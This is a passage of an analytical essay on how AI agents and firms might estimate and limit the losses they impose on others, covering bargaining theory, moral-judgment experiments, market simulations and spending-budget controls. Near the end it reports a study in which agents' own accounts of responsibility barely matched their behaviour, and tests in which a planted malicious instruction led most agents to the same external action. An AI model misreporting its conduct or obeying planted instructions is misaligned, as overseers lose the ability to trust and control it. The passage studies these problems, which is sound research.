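The smaller model's errors did no damage, though. If the second-highest bid is 65, a bid of 75 wins at the same price as a bid of 90. Similar errors would matter more in reports of harm, because agent 2's report helps determine what agent 1 pays even when the decision stays the same. The study gives truthfulness figures only for winning bids, so it doesn't show how accurate the price-setting bids were.

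Another of their tasks was closer to cost reporting. Three agents with private costs had to agree on how to divide five jobs, without payments to encourage honesty. They succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the strict message format and the need for unanimous agreement were too much for the small model, so the result is weak evidence about whether the agents would have reported their costs truthfully.

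*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The VCG proof assumes that each agent has one true value for each decision, but the same language model may rank the outcomes differently when its prompt changes. The paper proves that for any payment scheme, some set of prompts makes truthful reporting strictly worse than lying. This is a serious problem if the reported loss is supposed to be the model's own. If the model reports on behalf of a person or a firm, changing the prompt doesn't change what that principal would lose, only how well the model represents that loss. But the payments reward accuracy only if the model tries to save its principal money, and they can't correct mistakes the model doesn't detect.

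## An upstream and a downstream firm that learn as they bargain: finding the loss through offers

A VCG mechanism needs an operator to collect everyone's reports and carry out the decision. Without an operator, the acting agent and the affected agent can still bargain, and the sums they offer each other give clues about what each stands to lose.

Suppose an upstream firm gains 5 a day by letting waste into a river, while a downstream firm that uses the water loses 8. If the law allows the waste, the downstream firm can offer 6 for each clean day. The upstream firm then earns 6 instead of 5, and the downstream firm pays 6 instead of losing 8. Any payment between 5 and 8 would leave both better off. If the law lets the downstream firm forbid the waste, the upstream firm would have to buy permission for at least 8. It gains only 5 from polluting, so the river stays clean in this case too.

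The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who have clear rights and can bargain for free will reach the outcome with the highest total value, whoever holds the rights, and that the rights only determine who pays whom. Economists now call this the Coase theorem.

If the downstream firm offers 6, the upstream firm can infer that the downstream firm loses at least 6, assuming the downstream firm knows its own business and would really have to pay. The upstream firm doesn't need to know anything about the downstream firm's objectives. Since 6 is more than its own gain of 5, it knows that an unweighted cost-benefit gate would forbid the waste.

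The absence of an offer is much harder to interpret. Galiani's *AI at Your Side* adds a bargaining cost to Coase's example of a rancher whose cattle damage a neighbouring farmer's crops. Cutting the herd from five to three would save the two of them $150 in total, but reaching a deal costs $200. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he keeps three cattle without any deal. If he doesn't, the farmer would have to spend $200 to save $150, so the herd stays at five. The rancher then receives no offer, even though the two extra cattle cost the farmer more than they earn the rancher.

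### Learning what to offer

Coase's argument is usually stated for parties who know their own payoffs and each other's. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) asked in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* whether it still works when both firms have to learn these payoffs by trial and error.

The model is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each round, each firm chooses one of several actions, such as a production level, and receives a reward that varies by chance. The upstream firm's reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream firm's reward depends on both firms' actions. Neither firm knows the average rewards at the start.

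Scheid and colleagues assume that the upstream firm has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall per round, compared with always taking its best action, shrinks towards zero. Many standard learning algorithms achieve this.

Without payments, the two firms do worse together when the upstream firm learns well. A clean day costs the upstream firm 5, so if its regret after 1,000 days is 100, it has had at most 20 clean days. On each of the other days, of which there are at least 980, the two firms together are 3 worse off than they could be, for a total shortfall of at least 2,940. Scheid and colleagues prove that this shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds, however well the downstream firm adapts.

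The downstream firm then names an action in each round and promises a payment if the upstream firm takes it. The smallest payment that works is the amount the upstream firm gives up by taking that action instead of its favourite. For a clean day, that amount is 5. The downstream firm finds this amount by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in.

Suppose the downstream firm knows only that the upstream firm loses between 0 and 8 by keeping a day clean. It offers to pay 4 per clean day for a long stretch, and the upstream firm nearly always pollutes, so 4 is too little. It then offers 6, and nearly every day is clean, so 6 is enough. At 5, the upstream firm pollutes on some days and not on others because both choices are worth the same to it, and the search ends. The downstream firm has to keep each offer fixed for many rounds because the upstream firm is still experimenting, so a single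 refusal may not show that the offer is too low.

After searching in this way for every action, the downstream firm adds a small margin to each payment. It then uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to learn which combination of actions gives it the most after paying. In the river example, it learns to buy clean days, which leave it almost 3 better off than polluted ones.

When the upstream firm uses UCB, a common algorithm, the downstream firm's regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving its average regret per round takes sixteen times as many rounds. The joint shortfall is never more than the sum of the two firms' regrets, so the firms now move towards the best joint result even though each learns selfishly. Scheid and colleagues point out that the downstream firm never learns faster than the upstream firm.

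This guarantee means little for short runs. With ten actions and five million rounds, the settings in the proof allow for a search of about 6.3 million rounds, longer than the whole run. Scheid and colleagues simulated a case this size, so they must have used shorter stretches or ended some searches early. They report that the upstream firm moved to the best joint output once payments were possible. That output was 8, above the upstream firm's own optimum of 5, so the downstream firm was paying for more production. The method works the same way when the downstream firm pays for less production, as it would with pollution, but the simulation didn't test that case.

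### Which firm's loss the search finds

The search reveals what the upstream firm would lose by stopping. The upstream firm learns much less about the downstream firm, which stops raising its offer once it is a little above 5 and has no reason to disclose that it would have paid 8.

Scheid and colleagues show that their method also works if the downstream firm holds the right to decide what the upstream firm may do. The upstream firm then searches for the smallest payment that buys permission, which equals the cost it imposes on the downstream firm.

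| Who holds the right | Who makes the offers | What the search finds | What the upstream firm learns about the loss of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream firm | Downstream firm | 5 | It is at least about 5 |
| Downstream firm | Upstream firm | 8 | It is about 8 |

An acting agent that only has to decide whether to go ahead can stop searching early. Once the downstream firm has steadily refused 5, the upstream firm knows that polluting costs the downstream firm more than the upstream firm gains. To find the exact loss, the upstream firm would have to offer more than polluting is worth to it, and it would lose money whenever the downstream firm accepted.

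Both versions assume that the firms agree on who holds the right and that each payment arrives as promised. They also assume that each day's rewards are independent of what happened before, so the theory doesn't cover a river that stays poisoned. Both versions involve only two firms, and Scheid and colleagues leave larger groups for later work.

The no-regret assumption rules out bluffing because it applies to every long stretch of fixed offers, but a patient upstream firm might well bluff. Suppose it turned down 6 a day for 100 days. It would lose 100 compared with accepting, but if the downstream firm concluded that clean days cost 7.5, the upstream firm would earn an extra 2.5 on every day after that.

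Real negotiations can fail on several of these points at once. Scheid and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Jens Abildtrup and colleagues examined Danish waterworks that could pay farmers to pollute less. The farmers held the rights, as the upstream firm does here, but the outcome the theorem predicts did not follow. Abildtrup and colleagues attributed this to bargaining costs, imperfect information and parties who did not simply maximise their gains.

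### When both sides hold out

Even if bargaining is free and both firms know their own figures perfectly, they may fail to agree because neither knows the other's. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one buyer and one seller with private, independent valuations, where either might value the item more. They proved that no set of rules can always produce a trade when one is worthwhile and also meet three conditions, which Wang (2022) lists: both sides do best by being truthful, both expect to gain by taking part, and the rules don't require a subsidy on average.

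Here the downstream firm buys clean days from the upstream firm. Core2Learn's *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* uses an example in which each side thinks the other's figure is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range. Let the range be 0 to 10. Both firms write down a price at the same time. If the downstream firm's offer is at least as high as the upstream firm's demand, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

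Each firm has a reason to shade its price. In one equilibrium of this game, the upstream firm demands two thirds of its gain plus 2.5, and the downstream firm offers two thirds of its loss plus 0.83.

| Upstream firm's gain | Downstream firm's loss | Demand | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 5.83 | 6.17 | Clean river, at a price of 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 5.83 | 5.50 | Waste, though a clean river is worth 2 more |
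| 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 3.50 | Waste, which is the better outcome |

In the second row, both firms hold out for a better price and the deal fails. The firms trade only if the loss exceeds the gain by at least 2.5, so about 44% of worthwhile deals never happen. Most of the missed deals are small, and the firms still capture 84% of the possible gains on average. An upstream firm that took the offer of 5.50 as an estimate of the loss would underestimate it by 1.5.

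Better rules can't fix this, because payments that make honesty the best choice for both firms leave the same kind of shortfall as on the shared computer. If the upstream firm gains 5 and the downstream firm loses 8, the downstream firm would pay 5 and the upstream firm would receive 8, so somebody else would have to pay the other 3.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) cites the theorem as establishing that private information is a fundamental source of bargaining costs. However, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) finds that private information wastes at most half the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough.

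An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several proofs that trade also approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. But those results are of little use for pollution that affects a whole town. Unlike goods in an ordinary market, clean air reaches people who haven't paid for it, so each resident would rather let the neighbours pay.

Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose payments that don't require anyone to disclose private information. Each participant's payment is the gap between its own action and the market average, multiplied by a price tied to a public outcome. A firm that emits 12 units when the average is 10 would pay 6 if the measured damage later implied a price of 3 per unit, or 2 if it implied a price of 1. Firms that emit less than the average would receive the money. The scheme still needs an outcome that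 everyone can observe, so it can't be based on the neighbour's lost sleep.

### Bargaining by AI agents

Most everyday harms are too small to negotiate over. Nobody spends an hour arranging a €2 payment for a blocked driveway. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Krier, argues that AI agents could make such deals nearly free. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

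In his main example, a delivery truck's agent is planning a route, and one of the streets is home to a child with asthma. The family's agent knows how strongly they want to avoid diesel fumes and broadcasts a "clean air fee". The truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop their fees to clear the way. Unlike a ban on trucks, which would treat trivial and serious harms alike, the fee can differ by street, hour and household.

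Such a fee would spare the acting agent most of the estimation in the earlier cases. The van outside the stranger's house could look up the fee for stopping there for ten minutes and compare it with the fee for stopping elsewhere.

*The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, makes the economic case that AI agents may be able to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. An agent can run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, because its time costs so little. It may also help people work out what they want by spotting patterns in their choices.

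Low transaction costs don't remove private information, however, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem applies even when those costs are zero. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information to get better prices. They also warn that agents may misunderstand their users or pose as several people.

Owners may have a reason to make their agents stubborn. Suppose the upstream firm programs its agent never to accept less than 7 for a clean day. If the downstream firm's agent is flexible, this works well for the upstream firm. But if the downstream firm has programmed its agent never to pay more than 6, there is no deal, and the two firms together lose 3 a day. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) warns of a "race to the bottom" of this kind, because owners can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's. As evidence in favour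 of bargaining, it also cites a 2022 study in which learning agents cooperated better when they could make formal contracts with each other.

Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with residents who demand absurd sums. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, the software turns these into a single offer to the developer, and every homeowner gets the same payment. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating can prevent the deal without raising their own payment.

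That is true for most members but not all. Suppose three residents would accept 2, 3 and 6. If all must agree and all get the same payment, the price has to be 6 each, or 18 in total. If the third resident expects the developer to pay up to 30, she can claim 9 and get it. Krier would also charge people a regular fee based on the sums they claim, which makes exaggeration expensive. But a family that honestly claims a large sum because their child has asthma would pay the same fee as someone who exaggerates to reach that sum.

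In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh's chapter, Bryan (2025) doubts that institutions will adapt quickly. He asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that no human can understand, and how anyone could tell whether an agent represents the party it claims to. Inside a firm, workers may hide what they know from the agent because the information is valuable to them. Bryan expects AI agents to bring large benefits, though perhaps many years after the technology is ready.

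### Who bargains, and with what money

In such a system, harm to somebody without an agent has a price of zero. Krier replies that these people are already badly represented. The tenants who would benefit from a new block of flats rarely turn up to oppose the homeowners who object to it, and most don't know what they are losing. Their agents could notice the loss and form a coalition of 10,000 people almost instantly. He suggests public funding for those who can't afford an agent, much as courts provide public defenders. This would widen representation a good deal, though somebody would still have to speak for people not yet born.

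Wealth affects the prices people offer and accept. If the downstream firm in the river example had only 3 to spend, it could offer no more than 3, and the waste would continue despite the loss of 8. The upstream firm could correctly infer a loss of at least 3, but this is far below the true figure. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash, and that people usually demand much more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He therefore treats the starting rights as a political choice, and would settle some questions by equal votes instead of payments. A reader's comment on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, adds that richer people may also have better agents.

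Payments can also encourage threats. Suppose releasing the waste costs the upstream firm 1 a day in pumping and earns it nothing. The firm could still threaten to release it unless it is paid 4 a day, and a downstream firm that believed the threat would rather pay 4 than lose 8. In Scheid and colleagues' model the threat would fail, because a firm with no long-run regret wouldn't keep paying 1 a day to pollute. But an owner could program an agent to carry out the threat whatever it cost. The downstream firm can't easily tell a firm with such an agent from one that profits by polluting, since it never sees what the upstream firm would have done without the payment.

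Krier's best defence is the law. In his system, the state sets limits that no agent may cross, existing law determines the rights each agent starts with, and no one can buy the right to create dangers such as man-made pandemics. This would rule out blackmail, but it wouldn't stop a truck that may legally use a street from announcing a route through it just to collect money for staying away. Giving the residents the right to clean air would prevent this, because the truck would have to pay them, but it would also give every resident a reason to report asthma, whether or not they have it.

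## Language-model agents: guessing a stranger's loss from general knowledge, and the losses they cause

Bargaining works only if somebody answers. The woman whose driveway the van would block may be asleep or abroad, and she may have no AI agent to name a fee for her. A human driver could still guess what she would mind, because he knows what driveways are for. Language models, the programs behind many of today's AI agents, learn from enormous amounts of human writing and could make the same kind of guess without watching her, sharing her tastes or waiting for a signal from a server.

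General knowledge could cover some losses that the earlier methods miss. Lorries that shake a whole house don't change which bedroom the neighbour sleeps in, but anyone who knows about houses and people would expect him to hate the shaking. A robot with basic knowledge of cats wouldn't value a sunny cushion at zero just because it has no use for one.

### The absent neighbour

Psychologists have studied how people make such guesses. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, told participants about a rich stranger who offers a man called Hank $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue. The neighbour is on holiday and nobody can reach him for a week, but the stranger wants an answer today. Hank can refuse, keep the money, give it to charity or share it with the neighbour. Participants most often chose sharing as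 the most acceptable. Many would give the neighbour half, and many others would give him $5,000, which may be what they thought repainting would cost.

The researchers explain this as virtual bargaining. People imagine the conversation Hank and his neighbour would have if they could talk, and they accept the action if the two would probably agree to it. In a second experiment, 24 people answered open questions about the story. About three quarters thought the two men would agree, and nearly everyone said that in the neighbour's place they would accept half the money. Yet only 43% thought Hank could take the offer ethically. One participant wrote that it was unethical but that this didn't matter with a million dollars at stake.

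To imagine such a bargain, Hank needs to estimate his neighbour's loss. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment that measured such an estimate. 360 people judged ten kinds of damage, from a mailbox painted blue to a demolished house. Each person saw a single offer, either a sum between $100 and $1 million or a threat to shoot Hank's son. Another 100 people named the least money that would persuade Hank to accept the same damage to his own property. Approval rose with the offer and fell with the compensation demanded for the damage.

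The 2018 paper put this relationship into a formula:

probability of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × (offer − β × compensation)))

The weight β allows for trouble and hurt feelings on top of the basic compensation, and γ sets how sharply approval changes with the offer. If the neighbour would want $3,000 and β is 2, the formula predicts that half of people approve at an offer of $6,000, and that more approve as the offer rises. It works like a weighted cost-benefit test in which approval rises gradually around the threshold.

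The compensation figure is uncertain because one owner may be glad of a freshly painted mailbox, while another may treasure the one his grandfather made. Levine and colleagues therefore used the 90th percentile of the answers, a sum that would satisfy about nine owners in ten. An acting agent could do the same. It would overestimate most people's losses and still underestimate the loss of the man with his grandfather's mailbox, since it can't identify him from general knowledge about mailboxes.

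The formula also implies that nearly everyone should approve of painting a mailbox for $1 million, but approval of the money offers rarely exceeded 50%. About 60% of participants rejected every offer they saw. They seemed to believe that only the owner may decide what happens to his property, however small the loss, and the formula leaves this out. They would consider it wrong for an agent to act whenever its estimate of the loss is low enough, even if the estimate were perfect.

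The payment people consider fair is not a measure of the loss either. Many participants thought Hank should hand over half the money whatever the damage. If the offer was $1 million, that would be a hundred times the $5,000 that repainting might cost. Among the other answers, payments rose with the compensation people would demand, but only when the stranger's offer was large enough to cover that compensation.

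Another of the 2024 experiments tested whether people were simply adding up everybody's gains and losses. This time Hank picks a stranger, Steve, from the phone book and can earn $1 million by painting Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, whose house somebody else repainted by mistake. Of the 163 participants, 42% would have Hank accept and pay only Steve, 42% would have him refuse, and 10% would have him pay both. Nobody would have him pay only Carol, although her house had also been repainted. Less than 2% would have him give the money to charity, where it would probably do the most good, and less than 4% would let him keep it all.

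These answers are a problem for the plain cost-benefit gate, which would let Hank paint the house and keep the whole million because his gain far exceeds Steve's loss. Most participants who wanted him to accept thought he would then owe Steve money.

The experiments are good evidence about how some people judge such cases, but not about how accurate their guesses are. The stories were hypothetical, so nobody could compare a guess with what a real owner would have accepted. The participants were online workers in the United States, and people elsewhere may treat property differently.

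### What a language model would guess

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) gave language models the same kind of story. Their test, MoralExceptQA, has 148 short cases about three rules: don't jump a queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't jump into a summer camp's pool with a big splash. The model has to predict whether most people would allow an exception.

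Jin and colleagues also wrote a series of prompts based on virtual bargaining. Before giving its verdict, the model had to answer questions about the rule's purpose and what people would gain or lose if somebody broke it. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, scored 64 out of 100 with these prompts and 54 without them, on a measure that balances different types of error. Random guessing scored 49.

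Most of that improvement came from the queue cases. Hank's offers make up the 54 property cases, and there the prompts hardly helped.

| Method | Score on the property cases |
|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 70.6 |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 70.0 |
| InstructGPT with the extra questions | 70.7 |
| GPT-3, an older model | 72.6 |

Most people said no in 43 of the 54 cases, so a program that always said no did about as well as any of the models. GPT-3's lead of two points is smaller than the variation between wordings of its prompt.

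Jin and colleagues then asked InstructGPT to estimate the loss in dollars and compared its answers with those of the 100 people who had named a sum for each kind of damage. They measured the error on a logarithmic scale, where being ten times too high counts as much as being ten times too low. The average error was 1.77, compared with 0.71 for a separate set of everyday actions. If the logarithms are natural, these errors correspond to factors of about six and two; if they are base 10, the factors are about sixty and five. The model had particular trouble when several people were involved or when an object had sentimental value, like a mural painted by the neighbour's daughter.

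Jin and colleagues also found that the model's explanations left out 39% of the parties whose interests were at stake, such as the people in a queue who would have to wait longer. Leaving somebody out may be worse than estimating their loss poorly, because the agent then treats that loss as zero, as the robot did with the cat's cushion.

InstructGPT is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) contains a more direct version of the method. One of its prompts instructs a language model to simulate a negotiation between everyone with a stake in the decision, work out what each person would consent to, and treat the result as the moral answer. Another prompt requires a final answer of only yes or no, which leaves an operator with no estimated loss to weigh against the benefit or compare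 with what the affected person later claims.

A better model would probably come closer to the sums people name on average. But the same description of a house and a mailbox fits owners with very different losses, so even perfect knowledge of people in general gives only a range. The model could report that range and how much trouble it would be to ask the owner, so that the van's software could decide whether to ring the bell. To test the range, researchers would have to compare it with the sums actual owners demand, rather than the sums named by people imagining themselves in Hank's place.

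### Rerunning a market without the agent

Researchers can sometimes measure how language-model agents' actions affect everybody else. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated market where eight firms compete for 500 days. A language model runs each firm, setting prices, ordering stock and paying for advertising and research. Each firm starts with $500,000 in cash, and its score is its gain or loss by the end, counting leftover stock at resale value.

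The agents can't exchange messages or see one another's accounts. They affect each other mainly through the customers, who choose between all the firms' products or buy nothing. Each agent's instructions are to maximise its own firm's final value, so none has any reason to estimate other firms' losses or avoid causing them.

To measure one agent's externality, Yan and colleagues run the market with all eight agents, then rerun it with a simple rule-based program in charge of that agent's firm. Both runs use the same random numbers to drive the economy and the same seven other agents, though those seven may react differently.

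effect on rivals = rivals' total score with the agent − rivals' total score with the rule-based program

The table gives averages over three sets of random numbers, in thousands of dollars. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Agent | Its own gain over the rule-based program | Effect on its seven rivals | Effect on the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 |
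| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash did better than the rule-based program, but each agent's rivals lost more than the agent gained. An unweighted cost-benefit gate with these figures would have kept both agents out of the market. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model than Sol, gained nearly as much as Sol, yet its rivals ended up better off, so an agent's profits are a poor guide to its effect on others.

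Some of these effects depend on how the rivals react. According to the firms' accounts, Sol won more customers than Astra. Rivals of both agents lost revenue and cut their spending, but the savings exceeded the lost revenue only for Astra's rivals. Claude Sonnet 5 also spent more on research and development whenever Sol was present, and its score averaged $196,000 lower. If part of that spending was a mistake, it is debatable whether Sol imposed the whole loss. Yan and colleagues offer these explanations as hypotheses that still need testing.

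Losing customers to a better competitor also differs from having waste dumped in one's river, because when a firm cuts its prices, its customers may gain what its rivals lose. The scores in CEO Arena leave customers out. A gate that counted only rivals' losses could stop a firm from offering people a better deal.

The averages are also less certain than they appear in the table. Yan and colleagues repeated the runs for one set of random numbers twice, giving three measurements under the same economic conditions. Sol's effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash was +$112,000 in the first, −$125,000 in the second and −$207,000 in the third. Of the 56 effects of one agent on another, only four, including Sol's harm to Claude Sonnet 5, had an average larger than the standard deviation, a measure of how much the results varied between runs.

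Yan and colleagues also tried a different baseline, replacing each agent with a program that leaves the firm's initial settings alone. In this test, which used one set of random numbers, the effect on rivals changed sign for three of the eight agents.

| Agent | Effect on rivals, compared with the rule-based program | Effect on rivals, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +170 | −152 |
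| Qwen 3.8 Max | +68 | −500 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −199 | +102 |

Astra's rivals were better off with Astra than with an active rule-based competitor, but worse off than with a firm that did nothing. Both comparisons are valid, so the designer has to choose which one to use, as with the courteous car.

An agent in a real market can make neither comparison. It sees only the course of events in which it took part, and it can't restart the economy with somebody else in its place. Its owner could switch it off for a month, but other conditions would change too, and competitors don't publish their daily accounts. A simulation would need a good model of the customers and of how each competitor reacts. Yan and colleagues knew their simulator's rules exactly and could still establish few of the individual effects with confidence.

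### Asking agents about their own part

An overseer who can't rerun events might ask the agent how responsible it was for the outcome. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents' answers with their behaviour in a simple foraging game.

The game has nine locations. Those further out offer more food but a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each agent first played 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, each agent chose a location, and the pair went to the midpoint and shared the food and losses equally. After each round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

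A bold player in this game imposes a risk on a cautious one, because each step the bold player takes outwards moves the pair half a step. The predator caught cautious agents in about 15% of rounds when they played alone and about 42% when they played with bold partners, though their average reward roughly doubled with bold partners. Whether the bold partners left them worse off depends on how much they minded the risk, which we can't infer from the rewards alone.

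Okada and colleagues tested 800 Llama-3.3-70B agents, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold, and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game. Both groups moved towards their partners' preferences. People also responded when their partner had just moved towards them, but the agents showed no detectable response. The cautious agents conceded more than the bold ones, the reverse of what happened among people.

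To measure how much each player cared about its partner, the researchers fitted a model that gives the partner's results a weight w. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42% of the agents had a weight of zero or below. The researchers also measured how much more credit each player claimed for successes than blame for failures. If statements about responsibility reflect how a player treats its partner, players with a high w should claim less undeserved credit.

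People's statements about responsibility correlated with how far they had compromised, at −0.25. For agents the correlation was −0.15, and it fell to −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once the researchers controlled for the distance between the two partners' choices. The agents' statements were therefore almost no guide to how far they had compromised, and Okada and colleagues warn that oversight based only on such reports could be misleading.

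That warning seems right, though the evidence for it is narrow. The study covers a single model, much weaker than the best models of 2026, and the artificial personalities may have made the agents more rigid. Even among people, a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so their statements were a weak guide too. The agents were also dividing credit and blame, not estimating what their partner had lost. Still, an operator who wants to use an agent's account of the harm it does should first check that account against the agent's actions, which Okada and colleagues could do because they had a record of every move.

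### Rationing actions that can't be undone

If neither the agent's guess nor its own report is reliable, its operator can limit how many dangerous actions it takes. Companies already commonly do this by setting spending limits and requiring approval for large orders. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) extends the idea to groups of AI agents that share a single account.

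The paper's example is a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. If the price of some material jumps, all fifty agents may decide to buy at once. Each order is within the limit, but together they can put far more than $250,000 at risk.

Under the proposed system, an agent can't carry out an action with outside effects directly. It submits the action to a separate program, which works as follows:

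- It identifies the type of action from the tool the agent is using, without relying on the agent's own description.
- It looks up a charge for the action, based on the loss that would remain after refunds and other remedies.
- It adds the charge to a running total for the agent, for the agent's project and for the company.
- It refuses the action, or passes it to a person, if any of these totals would exceed its budget.

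In the simulation, the company can recover about 75% of an order's value on average. The charge is 52% of the order's value, higher than the average loss of 25%, because it is meant to cover the loss in 95% of cases. A $15,000 order uses up $7,800 of the budget, though the average loss is $3,750. The company can place 32 such orders before the program stops the 33rd.

With only separate limits for each agent, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 simulated runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. With the shared budget and fifty agents, the company never exceeded its tolerance. Stopping everything only after losses appeared worked less well, because by then the agents had already placed orders they couldn't take back.

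The budget that provides this safety also stops useful actions. It let through all the routine orders placed before the price jump but only 14% of the orders placed after it. Once the agents had used up the budget, even ordinary orders had to wait until the next period.

The charges also have to be roughly right.

| Charges used in the simulation | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
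| Correct | 0% |
| Half the correct figure | 32% |
| Final payments wrongly labelled as refundable | 77% |
| Correct for normal times, but recovery falls from 75% to 25% for all orders at once | 59% |

The last row matters because agents often react to the same thing in the same way. Mohammadi examined over 38,000 records of agents at work in two public tests. About 22% of the agents' tool calls were external actions such as paying, deleting or sending. When researchers hid a malicious instruction where many agents would find it, on average 84% of those agents took the same external action.

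With the budget, the acting agent doesn't have to guess what any stranger wants. The company only has to know what it would lose itself, which it can estimate from its records of past refunds and failed orders. If external actions make up about a fifth of tool calls, as in those tests, the system can also leave most of an agent's work alone.

But the charge covers the company's own losses, so outsiders benefit only when their losses coincide with the company's. Suppose an agent orders €10,000 of custom-made parts and cancels a week later for a full refund. The company's loss is zero, and the charge goes back into the budget, but the supplier may have turned away another customer and may be left with parts nobody else wants.

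The budget may also miss actions that look harmless one at a time. Those tests don't list reading a web page as an external action, but Wikimedia's experience with crawlers suggests that enough reading can slow a site for other users. The budget also wouldn't stop the delivery van from blocking a driveway, since that costs its operator nothing.

An operator could add a separate charge for outsiders' losses, since the design allows several accounts for losses that don't share a unit, such as money and deleted data. Somebody would then have to estimate those losses after all, though only for each type of action, not for each person. The simulation suggests that setting such charges too high is safer than setting them too low. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed orders by value went through, which the company would soon notice. At half the correct charge, the losses built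 up while the budget still appeared balanced.
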